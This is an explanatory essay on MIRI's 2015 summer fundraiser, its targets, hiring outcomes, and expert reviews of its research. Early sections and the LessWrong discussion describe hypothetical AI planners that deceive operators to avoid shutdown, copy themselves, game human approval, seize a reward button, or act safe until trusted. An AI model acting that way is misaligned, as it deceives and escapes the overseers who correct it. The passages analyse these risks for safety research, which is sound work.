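# MIRI's summer 2015 fundraiser posts by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger

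## What was the 2015 fundraiser, and how much did it raise?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran a fundraiser from 17 July to 31 August 2015 to pay for more researchers. At the time, it did mathematical research on how to keep smarter-than-human machines safe and useful, and it relied mostly on donations. It published a series of blog posts arguing that it deserved the money. The fundraiser raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any previous MIRI fundraiser.

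MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it took its present name around the time it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it shifted from public outreach to research. MIRI (2024) expected to prioritize policy and communications over research from then on.

The research concerned AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially smarter-than-human ones, pursue what people want. *Powerful planners, not sentient software* (2015), one of MIRI's fundraiser posts, explains why this might be hard. A powerful AI program would need a model of the world, which it keeps refining, and a planning procedure that uses the model to find actions leading to some specified kind of future. Neither part needs feelings or malice. The trouble comes from the specification, and MIRI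 compared it to King Midas getting exactly what he wished for. Suppose the program searches for futures in which cancer is cured. The fastest route in its model might involve covering the land with robotic laboratories and kidnapping people for experiments. The model would also predict that the program's operators would shut it down if they noticed, so the best-scoring plan might include deceiving them.

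MIRI quoted a more general version of the point from Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and one of those variables may matter a great deal to people. Simple fixes run into the same difficulty. A program with network access could copy itself to other machines before anyone unplugs it. A program that only proposes plans for human approval will favour plans that look good to the people checking them. The argument was a thought experiment about software nobody could build in 2015, and it assumed a planner with an explicit goal.

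Many of the people MIRI hoped to convince belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Effective altruists commonly compare problems by importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how little work or money the problem already gets). Neglectedness matters because the first few people to work on a problem can usually find easier things to do than the thousandth. In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, Soares (2015) argued to this audience that AI is important because science and technology cause the largest changes in human and animal welfare, and both are products of intelligence. On this view, automating intelligence would either speed up everything that depends on it or cut it short.

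### Why 2015 looked like an opening

Nate Soares, MIRI's new executive director, wrote in *An Astounding Year* (2015) that fewer than five people were working on alignment full-time in mid-2014. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of machines that outthink people, and within a year Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were citing it.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, brought leading AI academics and researchers from companies such as Google DeepMind to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet the few organisations that studied long-term AI risk. Soares had expected to spend the meeting answering objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were dangerous, but he wrote that he found a consensus quickly forming that there was work to do. He was raising money when he wrote this, but the conference also led to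 a widely signed open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI, a research priorities document that cited MIRI extensively, and $10 million from Elon Musk for research grants, of which MIRI won about $300,000.

MIRI changed leaders during this period. Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since 2011, left for a research job at the charity evaluator GiveWell, where he worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker then growing out of GiveWell. Soares took over on 1 June. He had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013 while working at Google, and had been a research fellow for little more than a year. In that time he had written a dozen papers, half as lead author. Six of the dozen belonged to MIRI's technical agenda, a set of papers prepared for the Puerto Rico conference and listing the open problems MIRI proposed to work on.

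He wanted to grow the research team, and MIRI had started looking for recruits before the fundraiser opened. It scheduled six summer workshops and ran a fellows programme for mathematicians and computer scientists. When the fundraiser opened, MIRI could already afford one more researcher, possibly two, and still have enough money to operate for a year.

### The end of matching

For its summer fundraisers in 2013 and again in 2014, MIRI relied on a few large donors who promised to match other donations dollar for dollar, up to $200,000. The 2014 matching funds came from Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall (MIRI 2014). Soares dropped matching for the 2015 fundraiser. In MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, posted on 1 July, he mentioned that GiveWell and Ben Kuhn, a writer on effective altruism, were sceptical of it.

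GiveWell's doubt was about honesty. In *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* (December 2011), GiveWell explained that it could easily have offered matches, because several donors planning six-figure gifts would have let it call those gifts matching funds. But those donors were going to give anyway, so telling small donors that their gifts would be "doubled" would have misled them. GiveWell called this illusory matching and guessed that it was the norm.

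Kuhn (2015), in *Does donation matching work?*, reviewed seven field experiments and estimated the gain from matching at roughly 20%, with high uncertainty. In one of the two studies he trusted most, a mailing to 50,000 past donors of a liberal political group, the offer of a match made people about 22% more likely to give but did not change the size of their gifts. In the other, a mailing to 15,000 prospective donors to a Lutheran charity, the offer left the response rate about the same but made gifts some 42% larger. Matching at two or three to one seemed to add little over one to one. Kuhn thought that other differences between campaigns, such as whom a charity asks and how, probably mattered more than the match.

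Soares conceded that GiveWell's premise applied to MIRI, because most of MIRI's large donors were happy to give whether or not anyone matched them. By GiveWell's definition, MIRI's earlier matches were therefore largely illusory. He also thought matching drew attention away from what the money would pay for and toward the dealings between large and small donors.

### The five targets

In place of a match, MIRI (2015) published five funding levels and a plan for each.

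| Target | Name | What MIRI planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continued growth | Keep all current work going; add one to three researchers to the five already working or signed |
| $500,000 | Accelerated growth | Grow to about ten core researchers; hire one or two type theorists |
| $1.5 million | Taking MIRI to the next level | Hire a "research steward" to spend much of their time recruiting top mathematicians; make better job offers |
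| $3 million | Bolstering our fundamentals | Run conferences, retreats and programming tournaments; start to extend the runway |
| $6 million | A new MIRI | Start further research teams with different approaches to alignment |

Type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science, underlies some of the programming languages in which people write machine-checked proofs. MIRI was interested in type theorists because it wanted to study programs that reason about programs like themselves. Soares explained in MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) that this required a language able to represent and check programs written in that same language. As far as MIRI knew, nobody had fully built one. At the $500,000 level, MIRI also hoped to pay visiting professors to spend a summer on its problems.

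The top target was vaguer. When a commenter on the forum LessWrong asked what the second approach would be, Soares answered that MIRI had several candidates and had not chosen. The commenter suggested a team to work on the long-term problems of artificial neural networks, which they thought would probably be the first form of human-level AI. This was a good suggestion, and MIRI's existing agenda did not centre on that work.

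MIRI would keep every donation whatever the total, so the targets were not binding and the plans were statements of intent. Unlike donation matching, though, the plans showed donors what the next dollar would fund.

### The posts

MIRI promised to answer questions on its blog every Monday and Friday, and the answers became the series below. According to MIRI's author pages, Soares wrote the launch announcement and most of the posts, and Rob Bensinger, the outreach coordinator, wrote three.

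| Date (2015) | Post | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Grants and Fundraisers | Soares |
| 16 July | An Astounding Year | Soares |
| 18 July | Targets 1 and 2 | Soares |
| 20 July | Why Now Matters | Soares |
| 24 July | Four Background Claims | Soares |
| 27 July | MIRI's Approach | Soares |
| 31 July | MIRI FAQ | MIRI staff |
| 3 August | When AI Accelerates AI | Bensinger |
| 7 August | Target 3 | Soares |
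| 10 August | Assessing Our Past and Potential Impact | Bensinger |
| 14 August | What Sets MIRI Apart? | Soares |
| 18 August | Powerful Planners, Not Sentient Software | MIRI staff |
| 28 August | AI and Effective Altruism | Bensinger |

Soares posted a separate pitch to effective altruists on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 July. Questions from its readers prompted "Assessing Our Past and Potential Impact" and "What Sets MIRI Apart?".

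### The result

Donations came in quickly at first, passing $250,000 about two weeks into the six-week fundraiser and $400,000 on 7 August. They did not pass $500,000 until the last week. On the morning of the final day, 31 August, MIRI (2015) announced a total of $543,373 in a last appeal. Another $88,584, or 14% of the final sum, came in after that.

MIRI (2015) gave the closing figure as $631,957 from 263 donors. Its later accounts give $632,011, a routine correction. The average was about $2,400 per donor, but few gifts were probably close to that, since people who announced theirs on LessWrong gave between $10 and $25,000. MIRI (2015) noted that many more donors than in past drives gave between $5,000 and $50,000. The total was about 42% of the third target. Since the plans went up in steps, it may be fairer to say that donors funded the second step and then covered 13% of the distance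 to the third.

The new design influenced at least a few people. One LessWrong donor gave $540 so that MIRI could "hit the type-theory goal". Another brought matching back privately by offering to match five gifts of exactly $1,001. Hoping to satisfy "the donation-matching skeptics", this donor added that the money would probably not go to MIRI soon otherwise. Other donors made all five gifts.

The 2015 fundraiser raised over 50% more than either of MIRI's previous two summer drives, and it drew more than twice as many donors as the 2014 drive. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) reported a total of $400,000, a record at the time. MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) reported "more than $400,000" from a little over a hundred donors. Both totals include $200,000 of matching money, but the comparison is still fair because, as Soares told the Effective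 Altruism Forum, the large donors who would normally have provided a match gave directly to the 2015 drive.

The increase doesn't show that the five targets worked, because MIRI changed its fundraising method in the same year that Musk, Gates and a bestselling book made its subject famous, and there was no control group. If Kuhn's 20% is about right, a match would not have been the main factor in the total. The result does suggest that MIRI could do without one.

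### What the money bought

MIRI planned for about ten core researchers and one or two type theorists if the fundraiser reached $500,000. The fundraiser passed that level, so readers can check whether MIRI followed the plan.

On 31 August MIRI had four researchers. Co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire had been there when the drive began, and Jessica Taylor had joined on 1 August. Soares announced three more researchers. Andrew Critch started the next day, Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer, was due in the autumn, and Scott Garrabrant was finishing a mathematics doctorate. Instead of a type theorist, MIRI had an intern, Jack Gallagher, who had begun to write some of its tools in type theory.

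MIRI had signed two of the seven researchers before the drive opened, so the total of seven overstates the drive's progress towards ten. One of the two was Taylor. The other was due to start on 1 September, which fits only Critch. That left Bárász and Garrabrant as the new recruits, and Bárász then postponed his start for personal reasons. Garrabrant arrived in December, and MIRI ended the year with a team of six. Six was the bottom of the range MIRI had given for its $250,000 target, and the drive raised two and a half times that amount.

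MIRI's (2016) review of the year was more positive, reporting that the team had doubled from three to six. MIRI had also used its stronger finances to support researchers not included in that count. After the summer fundraiser, it began to pay its research associates, who worked on its problems from other institutions. Garrabrant had been one of them before he joined full-time. In 2016, the visiting scholars programme became a three-week colloquium that brought in more than fifty researchers for short stays.

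MIRI's research team continued to grow slowly through 2016. MIRI limited hiring in the first half of the year to settle in the people it had. In August it still listed Bárász as due "at a future date" and was still advertising for a type theorist (MIRI 2016). By September it had seven technical research staff, including one in a junior fixed-term post, and had signed two more (MIRI 2016). It expected to underspend its budget because it had hired fewer researchers than planned. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), published in March 2017, again gave the number as seven. MIRI then expected to reach ten within three or four months and to leave the type theory post empty for at least another six months.

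Money was part of the obstacle. After years of raising and spending around $1 million a year, MIRI planned in December 2015 to spend about $1,825,000 a year. At that rate, the whole summer drive would cover roughly four months. A month later, in MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), Soares wrote that a team of about ten would need close to $2 million every year by mid-2017. The second target of $500,000 could start such an expansion but not sustain it, and a donor reading the July post might not have guessed that.

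MIRI's income rose to almost $2.3 million in 2016, but the team grew by only one. Few people could do this research and wanted to. MIRI already knew this in 2015, when it used the summer workshops and the fellows programme to ease what Soares called its "talent bottleneck". They led directly to job offers to Garrabrant and Bárász. Soon after the March 2017 review, MIRI hired two more research fellows, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google.

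## Why fund MIRI rather than leave the work to Google or universities?

Maxwell Fritz, an effective altruist who read the fundraising pitch, accepted that AI was a real concern but had "no idea whether MIRI are the right people to work on it", or whether their approach was right. Tristan Tager, another effective altruist who read it, asked what MIRI would do that Google wouldn't. Google had money, excellent programmers, successful products that used AI, several newly bought AI companies and an AI ethics board.

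Soares wrote in *What Sets MIRI Apart?* on 14 August that MIRI would do fundamental theoretical research that almost nobody else was doing. This is an argument from comparative advantage: donors should fund MIRI for the work it was better placed to do than companies or universities, given what each would otherwise do. He gave three reasons why companies and universities were not already doing this research.

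### The three reasons

Soares's first reason was that most AI scientists concentrate on the short and medium term. The field had promised too much and suffered for it, so researchers learned to choose goals they could reach within a few years. Soares thought this had served them well, but it had also made artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, nearly taboo. He said that no academic worked on alignment full-time.

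The second reason was the kind of problem involved. In *MIRI's Approach*, published on 27 July, Soares divided the open problems of AI into two classes. People can solve Class 1 problems in principle, but not yet with realistic computing power. Nobody knows how to solve Class 2 problems even in principle.

Chess was a Class 1 problem for decades. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game. No real computer can finish that search. Deep Blue used shortcuts to beat the world champion 46 years later.

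Soares's example of a Class 2 problem is writing a program that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. In his example, the programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, and doesn't care what the program takes apart to get the carbon. Like the cancer-curing planner, the program needs a model of the world, which it would use to search for the future with the most diamond.

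The program can build the model by brute force. It tries every possible smaller program as an explanation of its sensor readings, discards those that get the data wrong, and gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain. But each remaining program is a black box that only predicts sensor readings. Nothing inside it is labelled "carbon atom", so the diamond-maker can't look into a predicted future and measure how much diamond it contains. Any label would also have to keep working when the program switches from modelling diamond as atoms to modelling it as protons, neutrons and electrons.

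One way around this is to have a person press a reward button whenever the program seems to be making diamond, since researchers know how to maximise a reward by brute force. But the program would then pursue the reward rather than the diamond, and the highest-scoring plan would very likely be to seize control of the button.

MIRI found problems like this by asking what it still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler, for instance with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. It then kept only the problems that mathematicians could make progress on now, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to deal with, and that people couldn't safely leave for a machine to solve later. Soares thought that companies were best suited to Class 1 problems, and that academics mostly chose them too, by extending existing theories.

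His third reason was that MIRI had no competing priorities. Academics follow their curiosity and have classes to teach, and companies pursue profits. MIRI's researchers would not switch problems to win a grant or because one ran out.

Soares also argued that MIRI was developing basic conceptual tools, comparable to probability theory, that should make AI safer whatever the system's general design. He saw value in having these tools come from an impartial third party that answered to the public rather than to shareholders. He was not confident enough in any one group to stake everything on it, even if Google might look strong in 2015.

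### Does it matter that nobody else was doing it?

Soares was probably right that MIRI had this research almost to itself, but MIRI had chosen its problems partly for that reason. It filtered out crowded problems, and according to a footnote to *What Sets MIRI Apart?*, it picked the problems in its technical agenda in part because they seemed important but "don't appear to be on the default path". This is a sensible way to choose, since a donor gains little by paying for something Google will do anyway. But the lack of other researchers doesn't show that the problems matter, because researchers also leave problems alone when they are unimportant or hopeless.

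The post therefore answers Tager's question better than Fritz's, which was whether the approach was right. For that, a donor had to rely on *MIRI's Approach*, which uses selective historical evidence. MIRI listed Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability and Shannon on chess as people who worked out the theory of a subject long before anyone could use it. These are good examples, but they are all successes, and Soares did not indicate how many attempts to found a new field failed.

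The neglectedness argument was also less clear-cut by the time Soares (2015) told the Effective Altruism Forum that relatively little work had gone into aligning smarter-than-human systems. Musk's grants programme, to which Open Philanthropy had added $1.2 million, was several times MIRI's annual spending, so alignment as a whole was getting less neglected, even if the Class 2 part was not.

Soares offered some evidence of demand. When he described MIRI's work to industry scientists, some told him that the questions were important and that they lacked useful tools. Just as often, they told him that a tool sounded impossible, or asked why he thought anyone needed it. All three conversations tended to end with the scientist saying that the tool would be useful if MIRI could develop it, and "let us know if you find some answers". This is weak evidence, because the remark committed the scientists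 to nothing, a polite person would say it to any visitor, and donors had only Soares's summary of it. He also noted little pattern in which problem drew which response, which suggests that the scientists did not agree on what they lacked.

The third reason has a drawback that Soares didn't discuss. Grants, journals and customers distract researchers, but researchers also learn through them when other people think they are wrong. MIRI was partly free of these pressures, so it also got less of this criticism.

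### Objections from LessWrong

Soares, writing as So8res (2015), posted *MIRI's Approach* on LessWrong on 30 July. The commenter jacob_cannell was impressed by the case but thought MIRI was making the problem unnecessarily difficult, and suggested testing safety by experiment long before AI becomes superintelligent. Developers could start with a hundred childlike AIs, keep the safest designs and continue selecting as the population grew more capable.

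Soares endorsed a reply from another reader, eli_sennesh, who argued that experiments on weak systems only help if a safety property can be stated so that it still holds when the system gets more resources. The machine learning researcher David Krueger raised a related worry, that an AI might behave well only until it had gained people's trust. I find this the better side of the exchange because testing can't easily distinguish a safe system from one that has a reason to look safe.

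*MIRI's Approach* was less convincing about its preferred simplification, which was to assume unlimited computing power. jacob_cannell suspected that this assumption made the right method harder to find. Soares answered that anyone with too much computing power can choose not to use it. Kaj Sotala, another commenter, replied that the assumption could still direct attention to the wrong place. He argued that an agent with unlimited power can hold one true model of the world, accurate to the particle, and must then work out what "diamond" means when that model changes. A real system would instead switch between several rough models and have to keep its concepts consistent across them. Sotala expected ordinary AI developers to solve that problem through experiments, because no general AI would work without a solution. If so, the problem did not meet MIRI's own criterion of avoiding work that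 others would do anyway.

Soares answered the claim that intelligence is just a mass of approximations with an example from history. In the 1970s, programmers built "expert systems" out of hand-written facts and ad hoc rules, and they could have concluded that nothing tidier was possible. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge as networks of probabilities, which made a whole class of makeshift methods obsolete. Soares believed that AI was still missing several tools of that importance. jacob_cannell replied that Pearl's methods had displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them nearly everywhere.

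In the same exchange, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AGI builds its model of the world. He strongly expected the programmer to explain the algorithm, and wondered whether jacob_cannell instead expected the answer "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". The second answer is much closer to how developers build today's leading systems.

Wei Dai, commenting under MIRI's fundraising announcement, had already proposed neural networks as the subject for a second research team. Soares had asked for suggestions after naming some candidates, such as the researcher Paul Christiano's idea of reducing alignment to making reliable predictions about human behaviour, or projects that would appeal to mainstream AI and security professionals. Wei Dai wanted the team to study what happens when a neural-network AGI becomes very powerful but has learned values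 slightly different from ours, and how to teach such a system to do philosophy. New grants were funding work on making neural networks safer, but nobody was studying the long-term questions. The problem was neglected by MIRI's own standards, and it started from the technology that companies were actually using. Soares did not reply to the suggestion in that thread.

### Dewey's estimate

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed "highly reliable agent design", the core of MIRI's agenda. This work aims at a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and make decisions. Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for it. The version he found most convincing was that people may be unable to correct an AI once it is powerful enough, and even small design mistakes could be catastrophic.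 According to this argument, designers who lack a satisfying account of reasoning will make many mistakes, so they should develop one first.

Dewey agreed with much of this but doubted that MIRI's theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no case where a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone design or repair an AI. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which had been little used in practice. He was also troubled that so few AI researchers had taken up the work, even among those who cared about alignment and whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review it. He gave a mature version of the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research.

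He then halved this to about 10%, because he thought other research was more promising. He preferred training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people when unsure. This approach suited existing machine learning and didn't require researchers to notice and solve every important problem of reasoning in advance.

Soares replied that early design decisions can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose a way of marking where a piece of text ends, and decades later it was still a major source of security holes. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, and that Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of what basic theory can do. He said he did not expect every small bug to end in disaster. He thought a flawed design would most likely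 fail to work, or be so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. His reply dealt mostly with whether basic theory is useful, and much less with whether Dewey's alternative was better.

Dewey also raised an objection to his own view. He believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a real advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. So experts might be overlooking good work because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He didn't think this explained the AI researchers' lack of interest, because the reviewers seemed to understand the papers and sometimes admired them.

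Dewey's argument from neglectedness was better than Soares's. He agreed that others were likely to neglect this research, so a funder could make a large difference if it mattered, but he multiplied that difference by the chance that it would matter. A ten per cent chance was enough for him to be "excited to support at least some" of the work. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for it and was ambivalent about paying for more, whereas the 2015 fundraiser had asked donors to pay for growth.

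### What the companies and MIRI did next

Soares ended *What Sets MIRI Apart?* by saying that he would welcome more competition. Google DeepMind has since built a large alignment team, and so have OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which existed when he wrote. These teams mostly train neural networks on human feedback, test them, and try to understand what goes on inside them. In 2015 Soares had already listed transparency tools for neural networks among the safety research that companies did, which he regarded as different from MIRI's. His claim that companies would not take up MIRI's kind of theory has held up fairly well.

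MIRI changed its plans several times. In 2016 it added a second agenda, on machine learning. MIRI explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that this agenda allowed for the possibility that AGI would arrive soon and be built with methods not much more principled than deep learning, the training of large neural networks. This partly met Wei Dai's request.

In 2017 MIRI started another programme, which it made public in November 2018. Its researchers were looking for a new foundation for AI that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small corrections. They wrote much of their code in Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory, continuing part of the 2015 plan. Soares wrote that at least one of the new directions drew heavily on alternatives he had been considering in 2015. MIRI was still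 "not particularly focused on deep neural networks".

The 2018 announcement also undercut two claims from the fundraiser. MIRI would now keep most new results to itself unless it decided otherwise, partly because they might help people build more powerful AI. That may have been prudent, but an organisation that doesn't publish its research can hardly answer to the public for it, and the industry scientists who had asked to hear about any answers would mostly not hear about them. Soares admitted that donors would find it harder to judge the work. He also wrote that machine learning researchers were not using MIRI's theories, such as logical induction (a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements), and were not supposed to. The theories were meant for "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. This was not a complete reversal,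 since in 2015 he had compared the tools to probability theory, but he had also told donors that the tools would help every industry group design safer systems.

Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the main project of the 2017 programme had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, and he didn't know whether to blame the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject. His judgement applied to that project, not to the older line of research that donors paid for in 2015, which continued alongside it. In 2020 that research included infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider.

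In January 2024, MIRI wrote that there had been little progress on alignment compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI", and that most of the field was working on things other than the main difficulties. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. MIRI therefore turned to policy and communications, with the aim of an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term was still research. In 2018, Soares had used comparative advantage to explain why MIRI should leave outreach to others.

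By December 2025, MIRI was doing only a small amount of alignment research in-house (MIRI 2025). Its governance team was drafting an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, and Soares and Yudkowsky had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Tager's question is now easier to answer than it was in 2015, because a company in the race is unlikely to campaign for a worldwide ban on it. MIRI's independence from shareholders therefore probably matters more for this work than it did for its mathematical research.

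### The forecast

Soares also wrote in *What Sets MIRI Apart?* that he expected smarter-than-human AI this century, but not within ten years. The ten years ended in August 2025. MIRI wrote in its December 2025 appeal that "machine superintelligence doesn't exist yet", so he was right about the ten years, at least if "smarter-than-human" means better than people at nearly everything.

The first half of the forecast was right, but only narrowly. On 19 November 2026, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though they also might not. A week later, he reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The second half of the forecast can't be settled yet, but "this century" now looks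 cautious. MIRI's researchers had already shortened their estimates by 2023, when the median guess in a poll of most of them was that AGI was nine years away.

Soares argued for tools that would suit any kind of AI because he was uncertain when it would arrive. The commenters who expected AI to come from neural networks have been closer to right so far. One reader in the 2015 discussion of *MIRI's Approach* wrote that nobody sincerely believed superintelligent AI made from deep neural networks was right around the corner. In 2025 someone replied that this was "deeply ironic to read".

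## How could donors judge MIRI if they could not judge its research?

Fritz could not assess MIRI's mathematics, so he wanted to hear from impressive people outside MIRI who could. The fundraising pitches named famous people who took the danger of AI seriously, but he wanted to know which of them also believed in MIRI. Tager, a graduate student in mathematics, thought the papers didn't help much, because lay readers needed something more accessible and readers who knew academia would distrust papers MIRI had self-published without peer review.

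Bensinger replied on 10 August 2015 in MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact*. He pointed to MIRI's advisers, its publications and its influence on the debate about AI, and admitted that these would not convince the most sceptical donors.

### Influence and advisers

Bensinger credited Yudkowsky and Bostrom with much of the early work to develop and popularise the idea that smarter-than-human AI could be dangerous. The 2009 edition of the leading AI textbook and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* both cite Yudkowsky's ideas prominently. The research priorities document from the Puerto Rico conference included MIRI's technical agenda. In early 2014, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek named MIRI in the *Huffington Post* as one of a few small nonprofits doing serious research on long-term AI risk.

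This is good evidence that MIRI noticed an important problem early and persuaded serious people to think about it. But Fritz already accepted that AI was a real concern. The textbook came out four years before MIRI turned from outreach to research, so donors couldn't use a citation in it to judge the mathematicians MIRI had hired since. The priorities document is more relevant because it suggests that some AI specialists thought MIRI's problems were worth studying, but it doesn't show that MIRI was making progress on them.

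Bensinger also told readers that Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell and the donor Jaan Tallinn were all MIRI advisers. Their support is some evidence in MIRI's favour, since Russell in particular had a reputation to lose. But Fritz had asked for people with no connection to MIRI. Tallinn had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico conference. When the same few people advise an organisation, write about it and run the conferences that discuss it, their endorsements are weaker evidence than the same number from people who reached their views separately.

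### The publication record

MIRI had published seven peer-reviewed papers since Soares and Fallenstein joined in early 2014. Bensinger explained that MIRI first self-published its technical agenda so that people at the January conference could read and cite it. By August, the status of the agenda's seven papers was as follows:

| Agenda paper | Peer review by August 2015 |
|---|---|
| Overview of the agenda | Forthcoming in a Springer anthology |
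| Corrigibility (AI that accepts correction) | Conference paper at AAAI-15 |
| Decision theory | Shorter version accepted at AGI-15 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about smarter agents) | None planned; related results at AGI-14 and ITP 2015 |
| Logical uncertainty | None planned; related papers at AGI-15 and LORI-V |
| Realistic world-models | None planned; the same two related papers |
| Value learning | None planned; no related paper yet |

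MIRI did not plan to submit the last four papers because they were overviews with few new results. It later changed its mind about the value learning paper, which Soares revised in March 2016 and MIRI presented at a workshop on AI ethics that year.

Journals and conferences had also rejected papers from MIRI. According to Bensinger, reviewers had more than once found the results interesting but objected that "the AI motivation is just too strange". MIRI had therefore begun to submit stripped-down versions of its papers and post the full versions online.

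That was a sensible way to get published, but it made peer review less useful to donors. Reviewers can check that a proof is correct and new. If MIRI left out the part about AI, they couldn't judge whether the result would make AI safer, which was what donors were paying for. Three of the seven papers also went to the AGI conference, a specialist meeting for people already interested in general AI, so those papers are weaker evidence of what the rest of the field thought.

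Bensinger's best advice was probably to wait. He told donors who wanted a detailed independent assessment that academia was slow and that authoritative sources would probably need "a year or two". This was honest advice to give during a fundraiser, and his estimate was accurate, since the assessment came thirteen months later.

### Open Philanthropy's review

MIRI (2016) announced on 6 September that Open Philanthropy had granted it $500,000. Open Philanthropy published its reasons at length because it knew that other donors also found MIRI hard to judge.

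MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to see whether one more hire would contribute much. This made the review especially useful to donors who had paid for growth in 2015. Each of the first four papers went to two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) for review. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Only Christiano and Dewey reviewed the fifth result, on "logical induction", because it was still unwritten and confidential.

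The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy's advisers compared all of it to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

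Open Philanthropy published its reviews of three papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The best reviews went to Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar for work on software that must check a new version of itself before installing it. Kurt Gödel proved that a sufficiently powerful logical system can't prove its own consistency, so a program can't simply prove that a successor that reasons exactly as it does is trustworthy. Fallenstein and Kumar built a hierarchy with any chosen number of levels, in which each level can prove the one below it trustworthy. The outside reviewer called this "an important milestone" and estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project, but noted that nobody had yet tried it on a real self-updating program.

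One of Open Philanthropy's own advisers thought this was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". The adviser expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems, and so doubted that the problem would arise.

The harshest reviews were of a paper on making predictions when the right answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another found gaps in the proofs and thought it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power in a problem that arises because computing power is limited.

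### Why Open Philanthropy gave anyway

Open Philanthropy considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had doubts about the research. But it thought it could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Open Philanthropy was unsure of its verdict, since few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. Christiano had thought about these subjects longest and tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy also hoped that MIRI would bring more people and more varied ideas into the field, and that its new work on machine learning might turn out better. It gave part of the money to thank MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

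Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did. So the influence Bensinger had described did help persuade an expert funder, both as a past achievement and as a sign that MIRI might do something else useful and unexpected, but it did not change Open Philanthropy's opinion of the papers. Open Philanthropy also thought this influence had a downside, because MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment.

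### MIRI's reply

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted many of the criticisms. He had sent Open Philanthropy his predictions before the reviews came in. He gave the paper on delays only an 8% chance of a "good" rating from outside reviewers, so its poor reception did not surprise him. But he gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only 10%, and it did best. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone thought the result on delays was incorrect. After a reviewer questioned the proofs, he conceded they were "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

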